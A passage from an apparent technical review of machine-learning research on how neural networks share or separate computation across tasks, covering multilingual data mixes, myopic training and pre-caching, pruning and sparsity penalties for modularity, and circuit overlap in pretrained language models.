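Token efficiency can rise, though, simply because the model sees more text in other languages when a language is rarer. The two mixes that give language 2 exactly 10% of the data avoid this problem, because in both the model sees 120 million tokens of language 2 and 1.08 billion tokens of other copies. Perplexity on language 2 is 32.8 when all the other text is in one language and 35.7 when nine languages share it. In the last row, each rare language has only about 67 million tokens, but the model predicts it better than it predicts any language in the even mix of ten. A dominant language therefore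 seems to help in itself.

Schäfer and colleagues also kept the total data for each language equal and changed only the order. The model trained on a 90/10 mix for the first half of training and a 10/90 mix for the second. With three times the usual data, perplexity was 21.5 on one language and 19.3 on the other, compared with 22.2 on both after an even mix throughout. A model trained only on language 1 and then only on language 2 forgot the first almost entirely, and its perplexity on the second was 31.4, worse than if it had never trained on the first. These figures have no reported spread across seeds, so small differences may mean little.

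### What the copies share inside the network

The activations fit this pattern. The embeddings of twin tokens were almost unrelated in the even mix, with an average cosine of 0.02. In an unequal mix, the average was 0.28 (this mix was 90/10 according to the main text, but 95/5 according to the appendix). When Schäfer and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in both copies of the language, the cosine between its residual-stream vectors in layer 10 rose from 0.46 to 0.90.

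The gradients changed even more, with an average cosine for matching sentences of 0.07 after balanced training and 0.53 after 90/10 training. At 0.07, a step that improves predictions in one copy barely affects the other, so conflicting weight updates are unlikely to explain the poor result, at least by the end of training. More likely, the balanced network has learned English twice, and the two versions compete for capacity. That would also explain why its token efficiency fell to 0.64 with three times as much data, since capacity matters more when there is more to learn.

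The balanced model could have done better, since it improved considerably when the two copies shared even a small part of their vocabulary. The effect of imbalance grew with scale. The 90/10 mix gave better results than the even mix in both languages after 4.8 billion tokens of training, or in a model with about 300 million parameters.

These measurements are good evidence that the copies share representations, but activation patching between the copies would be a better test of reuse. Schäfer and colleagues ran a transfer test that gives some evidence of reuse. They fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks in language 1 only, and the models with a more unequal training history did better on the same tasks in language 2.

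### English and French

For the natural version, the team kept the model and the amount of data but replaced the copy with French books. In some runs English and French had separate vocabularies, while in others they shared any token that occurred in both.

| Token efficiency of the rarer language, 90/10 mix | |
|---|---|
| Copied English, separate vocabularies | 2.08 |
| French, separate vocabularies | 1.05 |
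| English as the rarer language, separate vocabularies | 1.10 |
| French, shared tokens | 1.27 |
| English as the rarer language, shared tokens | 1.33 |

Every value is above 1, while the even mixes all gave values between 0.82 and 0.91, so the direction is the same as before. But with separate vocabularies, which is the fair comparison with the copies, the gain almost disappeared. It also shrank with longer training, until the rare language did worse than it would have alone. Larger models, however, showed larger gains.

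The proposed explanation for the gain didn't carry over to English and French. With separate vocabularies, the gradient cosine was 0.04 after balanced training and 0.05 after 90/10 training. With shared tokens, it fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14. Unequal training didn't make the hidden states of translated sentences consistently more alike; the differences were small and went in both directions. Changing the mix halfway through training, which had worked well for the copied languages, made the English and French results worse.

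The hidden-state scores also need careful interpretation. In balanced models with separate vocabularies, French and English translations had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in layer 4, the same as identical sentences in the two copies. The copies' embeddings were unrelated in that model, so much of the 0.88 probably comes from directions that are active for any text. Comparing unrelated sentences would show how much.

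Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small rely on surface features of each language, which the copies share but real languages don't. This is plausible, but French differs from the copy in grammar, word order and the books the text comes from. A copy of English with rearranged sentences would help show which difference matters.

### Later experiments on languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) went back to small models and invented languages, training transformers with about two million parameters on facts about where and when people were born or died. The two languages had different sentence templates but shared the same names, cities and years. A model might learn a person's birthplace in one language and then be tested on it in the other. All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but their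 accuracy across languages ranged from 40% to 100%.

Some of these models learned to represent a fact in much the same way in both languages even though each language supplied half the data, so shared representations do not require an unequal mix. Blum and colleagues propose that whether a model shares representations depends on how easily it can identify the language of its input and how much doing so helps it predict the answer. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' finding that an easy feature can account for most of a layer's variance.

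They tested both properties by changing the data. Transfer improved when they added new facts that made each answer equally common in both languages, and worsened when they added the same facts in a way that exaggerated the existing differences. In models that read one character at a time, writing one language in capitals, with no other change to the text, also reduced transfer. These interventions are stronger evidence than the 0.97 correlation between transfer and similarity of representations, because the share of facts that appeared in both languages affected both transfer and similarity.

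This may help explain the copies. Every token in a copy with a separate vocabulary reveals the language, and the language rules out half of all possible next tokens. In a 50/50 mix, knowing the language saves one bit of uncertainty per token on average, and in a 90/10 mix only 0.47 bits. The model may therefore have less reason to separate the languages in the unequal mix. (This calculation is in neither paper, and it would take further experiments to test the idea.)

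For real languages, the evidence that training on unequal shares of each language helps is still weak. Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, trained models with about 110 million parameters on English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia, using 100 million tokens in total. The model trained on equal shares averaged 46.23 over many language tests. The best unequal mix, 60% Dutch and 20% of each other language, scored 46.67. They ran each setting only once, and 9 of the 15 unequal mixes beat the balanced model, which is close to what one would expect by chance. Hwang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general preference for imbalance.

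Their comparison of training orders is more convincing. In all 15 cases, starting with the dominant language alone and then adding the others in equal shares gave worse results than mixing the same text throughout. With 80% English, the staged model scored 40.81 on Dutch and the mixed model scored 46.59. This agrees with the copied-language experiments, where complete separation failed, although the second stage here still contained all three languages.

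Two papers report results consistent with a dominant language helping a model learn other languages, but they don't establish what would cause this. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the loss on other languages stayed fairly stable at first as one language's share of the data grew and theirs shrank. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports competitive results in Arabic even when 90% of the data was English, and finds features in the middle layers that several languages share.

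A larger experiment challenges the link between alignment and transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and some on equal amounts of English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They varied the share of a fixed vocabulary that the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, reserved for the languages in use. To measure alignment, they checked how often a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to any other.

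Better tokenisers made the languages much more alike in the first half of the network. For English and German, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences passed the test moved from layer 13 to layer 10. Transfer hardly changed. Von Rad and colleagues measured it as

transfer = (loss of the single-language model − loss of the joint model) / loss of the single-language model

with the same amount of text in the target language. For the languages paired with English, the averages under the four tokenisers lay between −0.19% and −0.69%. French gained a little from English, German was roughly neutral, and Arabic and Chinese lost. English itself did worse in every pairing, by 2.6% on average.

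Better tokenisers also led the model to use more of the same neurons when recalling a fact in two languages, according to an ablation test. Factual recall is a small part of predicting ordinary text, so this sharing may have benefits that barely affect the loss. Even so, the closer alignment of the copied languages may not have caused their higher token efficiency.

### One hidden state, many predictions

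A transformer predicts the next token at every position in a text. It uses the hidden state at position 10 to predict token 11, but attention heads at later positions can also use that state. Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones are therefore two tasks that share the same activations and could compete for room in them.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant now. This uses capacity that could have improved the current prediction. Under their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to be useful later, so there is no trade-off. For example, a model may need to represent that a sentence is a question to predict the next word, and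 the same information will help it predict the question mark.

A linear probe that predicts later tokens from the hidden state can't tell these two explanations apart. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training. The loss is a sum over positions, L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ, and the gradient for the weights as used at position i has two parts:

∇ᵢL = ∇ᵢLᵢ + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ ∇ᵢLⱼ

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the second improves later predictions that read the hidden state at i. Myopic training removes the second term. Later positions can still attend to the hidden state and learn to use it, but their errors no longer change how the model computes it.

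The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss without that restriction. Wu and colleagues estimate it by training one model with the restriction and one without. A large gap means pre-caching matters for the task, and a gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough.

### A task that requires preparation

The synthetic task makes breadcrumbs useless. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is

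yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, and is useful only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If it didn't compute the sines in advance, it would have to compute all ten at once in the second layer, which is much harder.

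With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model also learned to compute sines in advance when later positions rarely used them. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later position will use a given sine, yet the ordinary model's loss was only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

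As expected, probes found that the hidden state after the first layer contained the sine of the current number but none of the earlier ones, and that after the second layer it contained the earlier ones too. The probe couldn't have calculated the sine itself, because the sine of ten times a random number has almost no linear relation to the number. Together with the failure of myopic training, this is convincing evidence of pre-caching. It doesn't show that preparing for later predictions makes the current one worse, since copying the current number is easy and the network has spare capacity.

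### Ordinary text and multiplication

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token specialist reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions improves the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so the myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit without being trained to prepare information for later positions. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the ordinary model's gain from earlier text.

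The third row measures how much pre-caching worsens next-token prediction. The model in this row reads earlier hidden states from a frozen ordinary model, so all of its own computation can go toward predicting the next token. It gains only 0.02, which suggests that pre-caching does very little harm to the ordinary model's current predictions. Slight signs of the expected competition appear at the start of a text, where the myopic model did better than the ordinary one. It fell behind as more earlier positions accumulated.

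Wu and colleagues also tested the same architecture on multiplication, which is closer to the sine task. When multiplying four-digit by eight-digit numbers, the ordinary model got 99% of products right and the myopic model got 26%. The models received each number with its units digit first and zeros added at the end to fill a fixed length. Extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which could apparently use those positions for intermediate steps. On five-digit multiplication, they reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%, perhaps partly because longer inputs make the relevant digits harder to find. So the small gap between the two models on ordinary text depends on the task as well as the network.

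Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in both ways. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. But the team had too little data to train the largest from scratch, so they started from public checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training. Myopic training then had to change networks that might already rely on pre-caching. The gap could partly reflect performance lost in making this change, or it could be too small because some of the earlier pre-caching remained. The increase with size is therefore less certain than the GPT-2 result.

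### Features that seem useless for the next token

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add an explanation that Wu and colleagues had not treated separately. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, training will strengthen it there, and the same weights may then compute it at positions where it has no immediate use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. So finding a feature that is useless for the next token is not enough to establish pre-caching.

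Circuit sharing can't explain the result on the sine task, because the current number's sine is never useful for the answer at the same position. But it does seem to matter in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents squares that have no effect on the next move, though less well than squares that do. Rofin and colleagues tracked the gradients through training and found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped the model learn the squares with no effect, while the gradient from the immediate next move had no clear effect on learning them.

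They also repeated myopic training with very small models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a gap of 0.76. That is six times the gap in the much larger GPT-2, so how much pre-caching matters can't be predicted from model size alone.

But the two gaps may not measure quite the same thing. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after those matrices, so the matrices would learn only from each position's attention to itself. Their myopic model may therefore be bad at using information from earlier positions, as well as unable to prepare for later ones. Running both versions on the same stories would show how much this difference matters.

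Even with the larger gap, the myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary models did. These features help predict the next word, so they are good candidates for breadcrumbs. Pre-caching had more influence on a feature that tracked a passage's position in the original story.

Rofin and colleagues ablated individual features in Gemma 2, a pretrained language model with about two billion parameters, and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on those that mainly affected the next one. This supports breadcrumbs as the reason probes can read future tokens, at least over short distances. The features with the most extreme ratios between the two effects, in either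 direction, were more often related to code and other formal text.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also finds that the task affects how far ahead the information in a model's internal computations reaches. In models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, the computations contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network, they contained much more about tokens further ahead. This measurement alone can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, but the result fits the contrast between ordinary text and the sine task.

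### How much carried over

The English and French experiment confirmed that a frequent language can help a rare one, mainly when the two share tokens or the model is larger. Neither that experiment nor any later one has established, for real languages, that imbalance makes the representations more alike or that a changing mix can improve both languages.

Blocking the influence of later predictions on what GPT-2 computes at earlier positions raised the loss, which confirmed that this influence exists. The model showed little of the dependence on preparation that the sine task had been built to produce, and the influence barely worsened the current prediction. Wu and colleagues measured this last effect only in GPT-2, so whether it grows in larger models remains open. A test would need large models trained from scratch with and without the influence blocked, along with a next-token specialist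 for each size.

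## Trying to separate tasks by pruning and sparsity

Researchers can try to split a trained network into one piece per task instead of testing it part by part. They do this by pruning, which removes components permanently. If each piece works as well alone as it did in the whole network, the tasks weren't sharing much. If the pieces work worse alone, the tasks overlap, though they may not use the same computation. Researchers can also change the training objective, for example by adding a penalty on connections. If the same tasks can then be separated, the earlier sharing depended on the training as well as on the tasks.

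### Parity tasks built from simpler ones

The multitask version of sparse parity (whether the sum of a few input bits is odd) adds control bits that indicate which bits to count. These tasks are largely independent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, fitted one parameter of a simple mathematical model to a network learning a single parity task. The model predicted when a network trained on five such tasks would learn each one, based on how often each task appeared. These predictions would be unlikely to succeed if the tasks strongly helped or hindered each other.

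Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, made some tasks depend on others. In their compositional multitask sparse parity, each simple task has its own group of bits, and several control bits can be on at once. The network then has to give the parity of all the selected groups together. In this small example, the first task uses task bits 1 and 4, and the second uses bits 2 and 5:

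| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer (1 = odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101110 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 101110 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101110 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The composite answer in the last row is 1 whenever the two simple answers differ, so a network that already computes both needs only one more step to produce it.

The main experiment had 64 task bits, four simple tasks of four bits each, and one composite task that used all 16 of those bits. The networks were MLPs with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When training included all five tasks, the networks learned the simple ones first, and 27 of 40 went on to learn the composite. When training included only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it, although they saw at least as many composite examples. A rough explanation is that there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to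 choose 4.

This resembles Park's crossing task, which also needed a partner task. The natural explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them, which would be reuse. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite much faster than networks with one, even with about the same number of parameters. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons also learned it, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing the simple tasks with ones on bits that the composite doesn't use would show how much of the help depends on the shared bits.

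### What pruning left behind

For the pruning experiments, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two task families that had no bits in common. Each family had three simple tasks and their composite. They aimed to keep the first family's composite and remove the second's.

They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the first composite, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons. Accuracy fell quickly, so they trained the pruned network on that composite for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the composite from scratch, so any recovery had to build on what pruning had left.

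The separation was often incomplete. Even when the network was pruned as far as possible without losing the first composite, it could often regain some accuracy on the second. Some neurons mattered for most tasks in both families. The result depended heavily on the seed, and in some networks the same procedure removed the second composite.

Since the families have no bits in common, they can't reuse each other's simple parities. They might still share the step that combines three simple answers, or just occupy the same neurons, as features in superposition do. The scores can't distinguish these cases. The scores also use the absolute change in loss, so pruning keeps neurons that have a large effect on the first composite, whether they help or harm it.

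Michaud and colleagues then trained the unpruned networks further on the first composite with a group lasso penalty:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. The penalty shrinks a group just as strongly when its weights are small as when they are large, so it can reduce a whole neuron to zero. After 10,000 steps, the networks tolerated much heavier pruning, and no level of pruning recovered the second composite.

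This shows that training can make one task easy to isolate, but not that both tasks can coexist in separate parts, because the extra training contained no examples of the second composite and penalised the neurons it needed. Training on both composites with the penalty would test whether they can coexist. A run with the same extra training and no penalty would show how much of the lost performance was ordinary forgetting.

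Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model, to specialise it in Python code. Removing the components that seemed least important for Python worked better at first than removing random ones, but after enough retraining the two methods gave almost the same loss. This suggests that the model has no clearly separate Python components. However, the importance scores were quick estimates, and for dimensions of the residual stream they barely correlated with the true effect of ablation (0.05 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.80 for neurons).

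### Five arithmetic rules and a penalty on every weight

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, kept all the tasks in training while applying the penalty. Their October 2026 experiments use an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 units. It reads two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and gives the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own block of seven outputs. The objective is

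L = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅)/5 + λ Σ_B mean|w|

where the sum runs over the weight matrices B and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main comparison, the strengths are labelled 0, 1, 5 and 10, and λ is a fifth of the label.

After training, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero, one at a time, and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any whose score was practically zero, and switched off everything else except the biases. Each remaining subnetwork kept much of its accuracy on its own rule and lost more on the others.

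The modularity score M measures how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. Let q_r be a weight's importance for rule r, divided by the average squared size of that rule's output, and set to zero if the weight is outside the rule's mask. With a = Σ_r q_r and p_r = q_r/a, the weight's concentration is

z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters for only one rule has z = 1, one that matters equally for two has z = 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five has z = 0. M is the average over the weights in a matrix, with more important weights counting for more:

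M = Σ a·z / Σ a

Without the penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the matrices leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With a penalty of strength 5, the median in the third matrix rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. At strength 10, it ended at 0.874. The second matrix reached intermediate values, while the first stayed weakly specialised, with many weights that mattered for several rules.

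Penalising squared weights gave larger masks, lower accuracy and less specialisation in the deeper matrices than penalising their absolute size. The squared penalty pushes a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it leaves many small connections in place that the absolute penalty can remove.

### How much the modularity score shows

The separate output blocks may favour specialised late layers. If the penalty leaves a unit in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight leading into that unit affects only that rule. The blocks can't be the whole explanation, because the networks without the penalty had them too. But the penalty might have a much weaker effect in a network with a task token and one shared output block, where the last hidden layer feeds outputs that every rule uses.

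Shared early weights are weak evidence of reuse, because all five rules take the same two numbers as input. An early weight may matter for several rules only because it passes on an input bit that they all depend on.

The size of the masks also affects M. If five masks were random and unrelated, and every selected weight were equally important, M would be about 0.51 with each mask keeping 25% of the weights and 0.88 with each keeping 5%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Without the penalty, the selection rule made the masks keep close to a quarter of the weights, however many the rules needed. The scores observed without the penalty were well below 0.51, so the rules' important weights overlapped more than chance would predict. At strength 5 the masks were much smaller, which could account for much of the rise to 0.883, but the high score still means that the rules depend mostly on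 different weights. A comparison with random masks of the same size would show whether the penalty separated the rules further than smaller masks alone would.

Mask size is more informative when considered with accuracy. Without the penalty, masks that kept a quarter of the weights did not fully preserve a rule. At penalty strength 1, masks of similar size worked much better, and at strength 5, far smaller masks kept accuracy close to the full network's. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty makes a rule easier to isolate.

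Shi and colleagues measure accuracy by counting individual bits, so their accuracies need a baseline. An output of all zeros gets about 69% of the bits of a² right and 57% of the bits of ab or a(a + b) (these figures are not in the paper), because these results contain more zeros than ones. A subnetwork can therefore appear to keep much of its accuracy on a rule it no longer computes. They also built and tested the masks on the same held-out examples, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

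Shi and colleagues also ran a narrower check on a transformer with two layers and vectors of width 32, which reads each of the two numbers as one token. In 23 runs, the masks again preserved their own rules better than the other rules, though the difference varied between rules. This shows that the masks can isolate rules in a small transformer. But Shi and colleagues trained the transformer at only one penalty strength, so it remains unclear whether the penalty is responsible.

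### Recombining the modules

The fifth rule, a(a + b), can be built from the others. Shi and colleagues ran the addition subnetwork, rounded its outputs to bits, and fed the result and a into the multiplication subnetwork. In a second version, they computed a² and ab separately and added them. Both versions worked without retraining, and at strengths 5 and 10 they matched or beat the full network on a(a + b).

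Mondorf and colleagues merged string-operation circuits inside one network. Here each module is a separate copy, and the experimenters pass the numbers between the copies. The network was trained to read numbers as bits, so it would be surprising if this failed with modules that add and multiply well. Running the full network twice in the same way would be a useful control.

The successful recombination confirms that the modules still compute their own rules, but not that the original network used addition or multiplication to compute a(a + b). If anything, the recombined modules sometimes doing better than the original network suggests that it had not made full use of them.

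### Signs of competition between the rules

In a smaller experiment on competition, Shi and colleagues multiplied one rule's loss by five. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved average accuracy across the five rules. Emphasising a² or b² helped that rule but hurt the others on average, while emphasising a + b lowered accuracy on both addition and the other rules. These results are hard to explain as a simple contest for capacity. Each change also made the penalty relatively weaker, because the penalty stayed the same while the total weight on the task losses rose.

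The second experiment compared joint training with five separate networks, each the same size as the joint one. The joint networks got 76% of bits right on average and the separate ones 87%. This could mean that the rules compete, but joint training also divides each rule's loss by five without reducing the penalty, which makes the penalty five times as strong relative to that rule's loss. A fair comparison would scale the penalty to match and use more than three seeds.

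### Removing a head to improve one task

If two tasks conflict inside a network, removing the part that serves one might improve the other. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter asked in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026) whether such an improvement can be confined to a few attention heads.

To show how training could produce such heads, they built a simplified attention model with three heads. U, V and W are each randomly +1 or −1, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers:

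| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

The model's output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with each weight added up over the three heads. The average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Task A needs w₀ = 0 and task B needs w₀ = a. Joint training converges to w₀ = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task.

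The weights can be divided among the heads in many ways that give this output. Nguyen and colleagues proved that when training starts from very small random weights, each input ends up almost entirely in one head, and each of the three heads is equally likely to carry it. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, the head that carries U carries neither V nor W. In that case, removing the head sets w₀ to almost zero and leaves the other weights nearly unchanged. With a = 2, the error on A falls from 1 to 0, but the error on B rises by more, from 1 to 4.

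The model therefore reaches the best joint solution it can, but removing a head still improves one task. More capacity of the same kind wouldn't help, because no single value of w₀ suits both tasks. A more flexible network could avoid the conflict by using the zero in each input to identify the task, and then using U only for B.

Nguyen and colleagues developed this theory after removing heads from three pretrained language models with about three billion parameters each. For each of four benchmarks, they tried removing every head alone, then tried all combinations of up to three from the ten best candidates. They chose the heads on one set of questions and measured the effect on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by between 1.29 and 13.10 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3's arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the other gains are small, such as one of 1.6 points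 in code generation, which amounts to eight more problems solved out of 500.

These improvements are evidence that some heads interfere with some tasks, but not that the heads serve competing tasks, because the experiment measured each removal only on the benchmark it was chosen to improve. Nguyen and colleagues say their theory doesn't identify the cause of the gains. A simple first way to check for a trade-off would be to test the same models on the other three benchmarks.

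### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built sparsity into language models from the start. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, and they reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

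They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or closing a list with the correct number of brackets (one or two). The search switched off as many neurons and channels as possible, replacing each with its average value, while keeping the loss on the task below a target.

The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Some of this reduction follows from the design, since a dense model has a nonzero weight between almost every pair of parts that can connect. Ablating only a circuit's parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They were also small enough to follow by hand. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.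 Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Small circuits for individual tasks can still overlap. Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuits, but comparing their overlap across the 20 tasks would be more informative here. The task of closing strings uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, especially in more complex circuits, though much less than in dense models.

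With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so some of the benefit comes from having more neurons and channels to spread the features over. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of this difference arises because training methods and hardware suit dense matrices better, so it doesn't directly measure how much dense models gain from sharing. They also found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

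## What has been found in pretrained language models

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by forcing most weights to zero. Ordinary language models are dense, and they learn from text that nobody has divided into tasks. Researchers have checked only some of the small-model findings in such models. In the English and French experiments and the GPT-2 experiments on future tokens, for example, the effects were weaker than in the synthetic tasks. Other findings would take a lot of computation to check. Repeating the experiments of Both and colleagues would require training many language models of different sizes, with and without a particular kind of text.

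Testing whether tasks share internal parts takes far fewer resources when the models are already trained. Li and Subramani tested this for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Two of the five are fine-tuned versions of two others, so the sample is closer to three independent models.

### Heads and blocks, or single neurons

The tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, naming the person who receives something, answering a multiple-choice question about colours, and answering easy and hard school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit is the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

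They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The table shows how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the circuit for the whole task. It also shows the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is turned off than when another task's circuit is.

| Units | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
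|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits are made of attention heads and blocks, examples of the same task use mostly the same components, but so do different tasks. Ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage to performance on a task as ablating the task's own circuit. When circuits are made of neurons, they are specific to their tasks and hardly overlap between tasks, except for the two sets of science questions. But most neurons in one example's circuit appear in fewer than half of the circuits for other examples of the same task.

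The two results are compatible. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 9,216 neurons. If two tasks each used 100 neurons in every block, with none in common, their circuits would overlap completely at the level of blocks but not at all at the level of neurons. Two tasks can also share a neuron but use it for different features.

Li and Subramani therefore also tried the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and had a tenth as many units. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent, mostly because of addition, where the recurring share rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The model may therefore add using a fairly stable set of features spread over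 many neurons.

The near-zero gap for heads and blocks is weaker evidence of sharing than it seems, because the circuits are so large. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B it includes all 28. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

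Addition also differed from the other five tasks when the ablation was limited to components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Ablating addition's exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to all six circuits. One of the heads puts about three quarters of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the content that matters for each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names when the model has to name a person. This second head could do the same job in every task, like the mover heads in GPT-2, but its attention pattern doesn't show what it copies or whether later layers use it.

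### Different methods find different circuits

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component. EAP-IG and RelP estimate its effect for all components at once. Apart from the sign, both compute

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · g_c

where x is the original question, x′ is a version with a different answer, and a_c is the component's activation. The last factor, g_c, estimates how strongly the model's score for the right answer responds to small changes in that activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient at five points between the two inputs. RelP uses a modified gradient that treats parts of the network's nonlinear operations as constants.

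This difference changed the circuits almost completely. The two methods' circuits for one task overlap less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components it selected, and there are only 26 MLP blocks to select from. Any two of its circuits there overlapped by at least 0.62, and in some cases the circuits for the logic and people-naming tasks were identical.

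RelP's gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks also mattered less overall than EAP-IG's, which limits how specific to a task they could be. Compared with ablating a random set, ablating them lowered accuracy by an extra 11% of its original value, against 56% for EAP-IG.

The type of ablation made less difference. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the gaps for heads and blocks were 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the gaps for neurons were 36.1 and 30.7 points. A claim that two tasks share a circuit is therefore hard to interpret without the unit, the search method and the circuit's size.

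### Adding with angles

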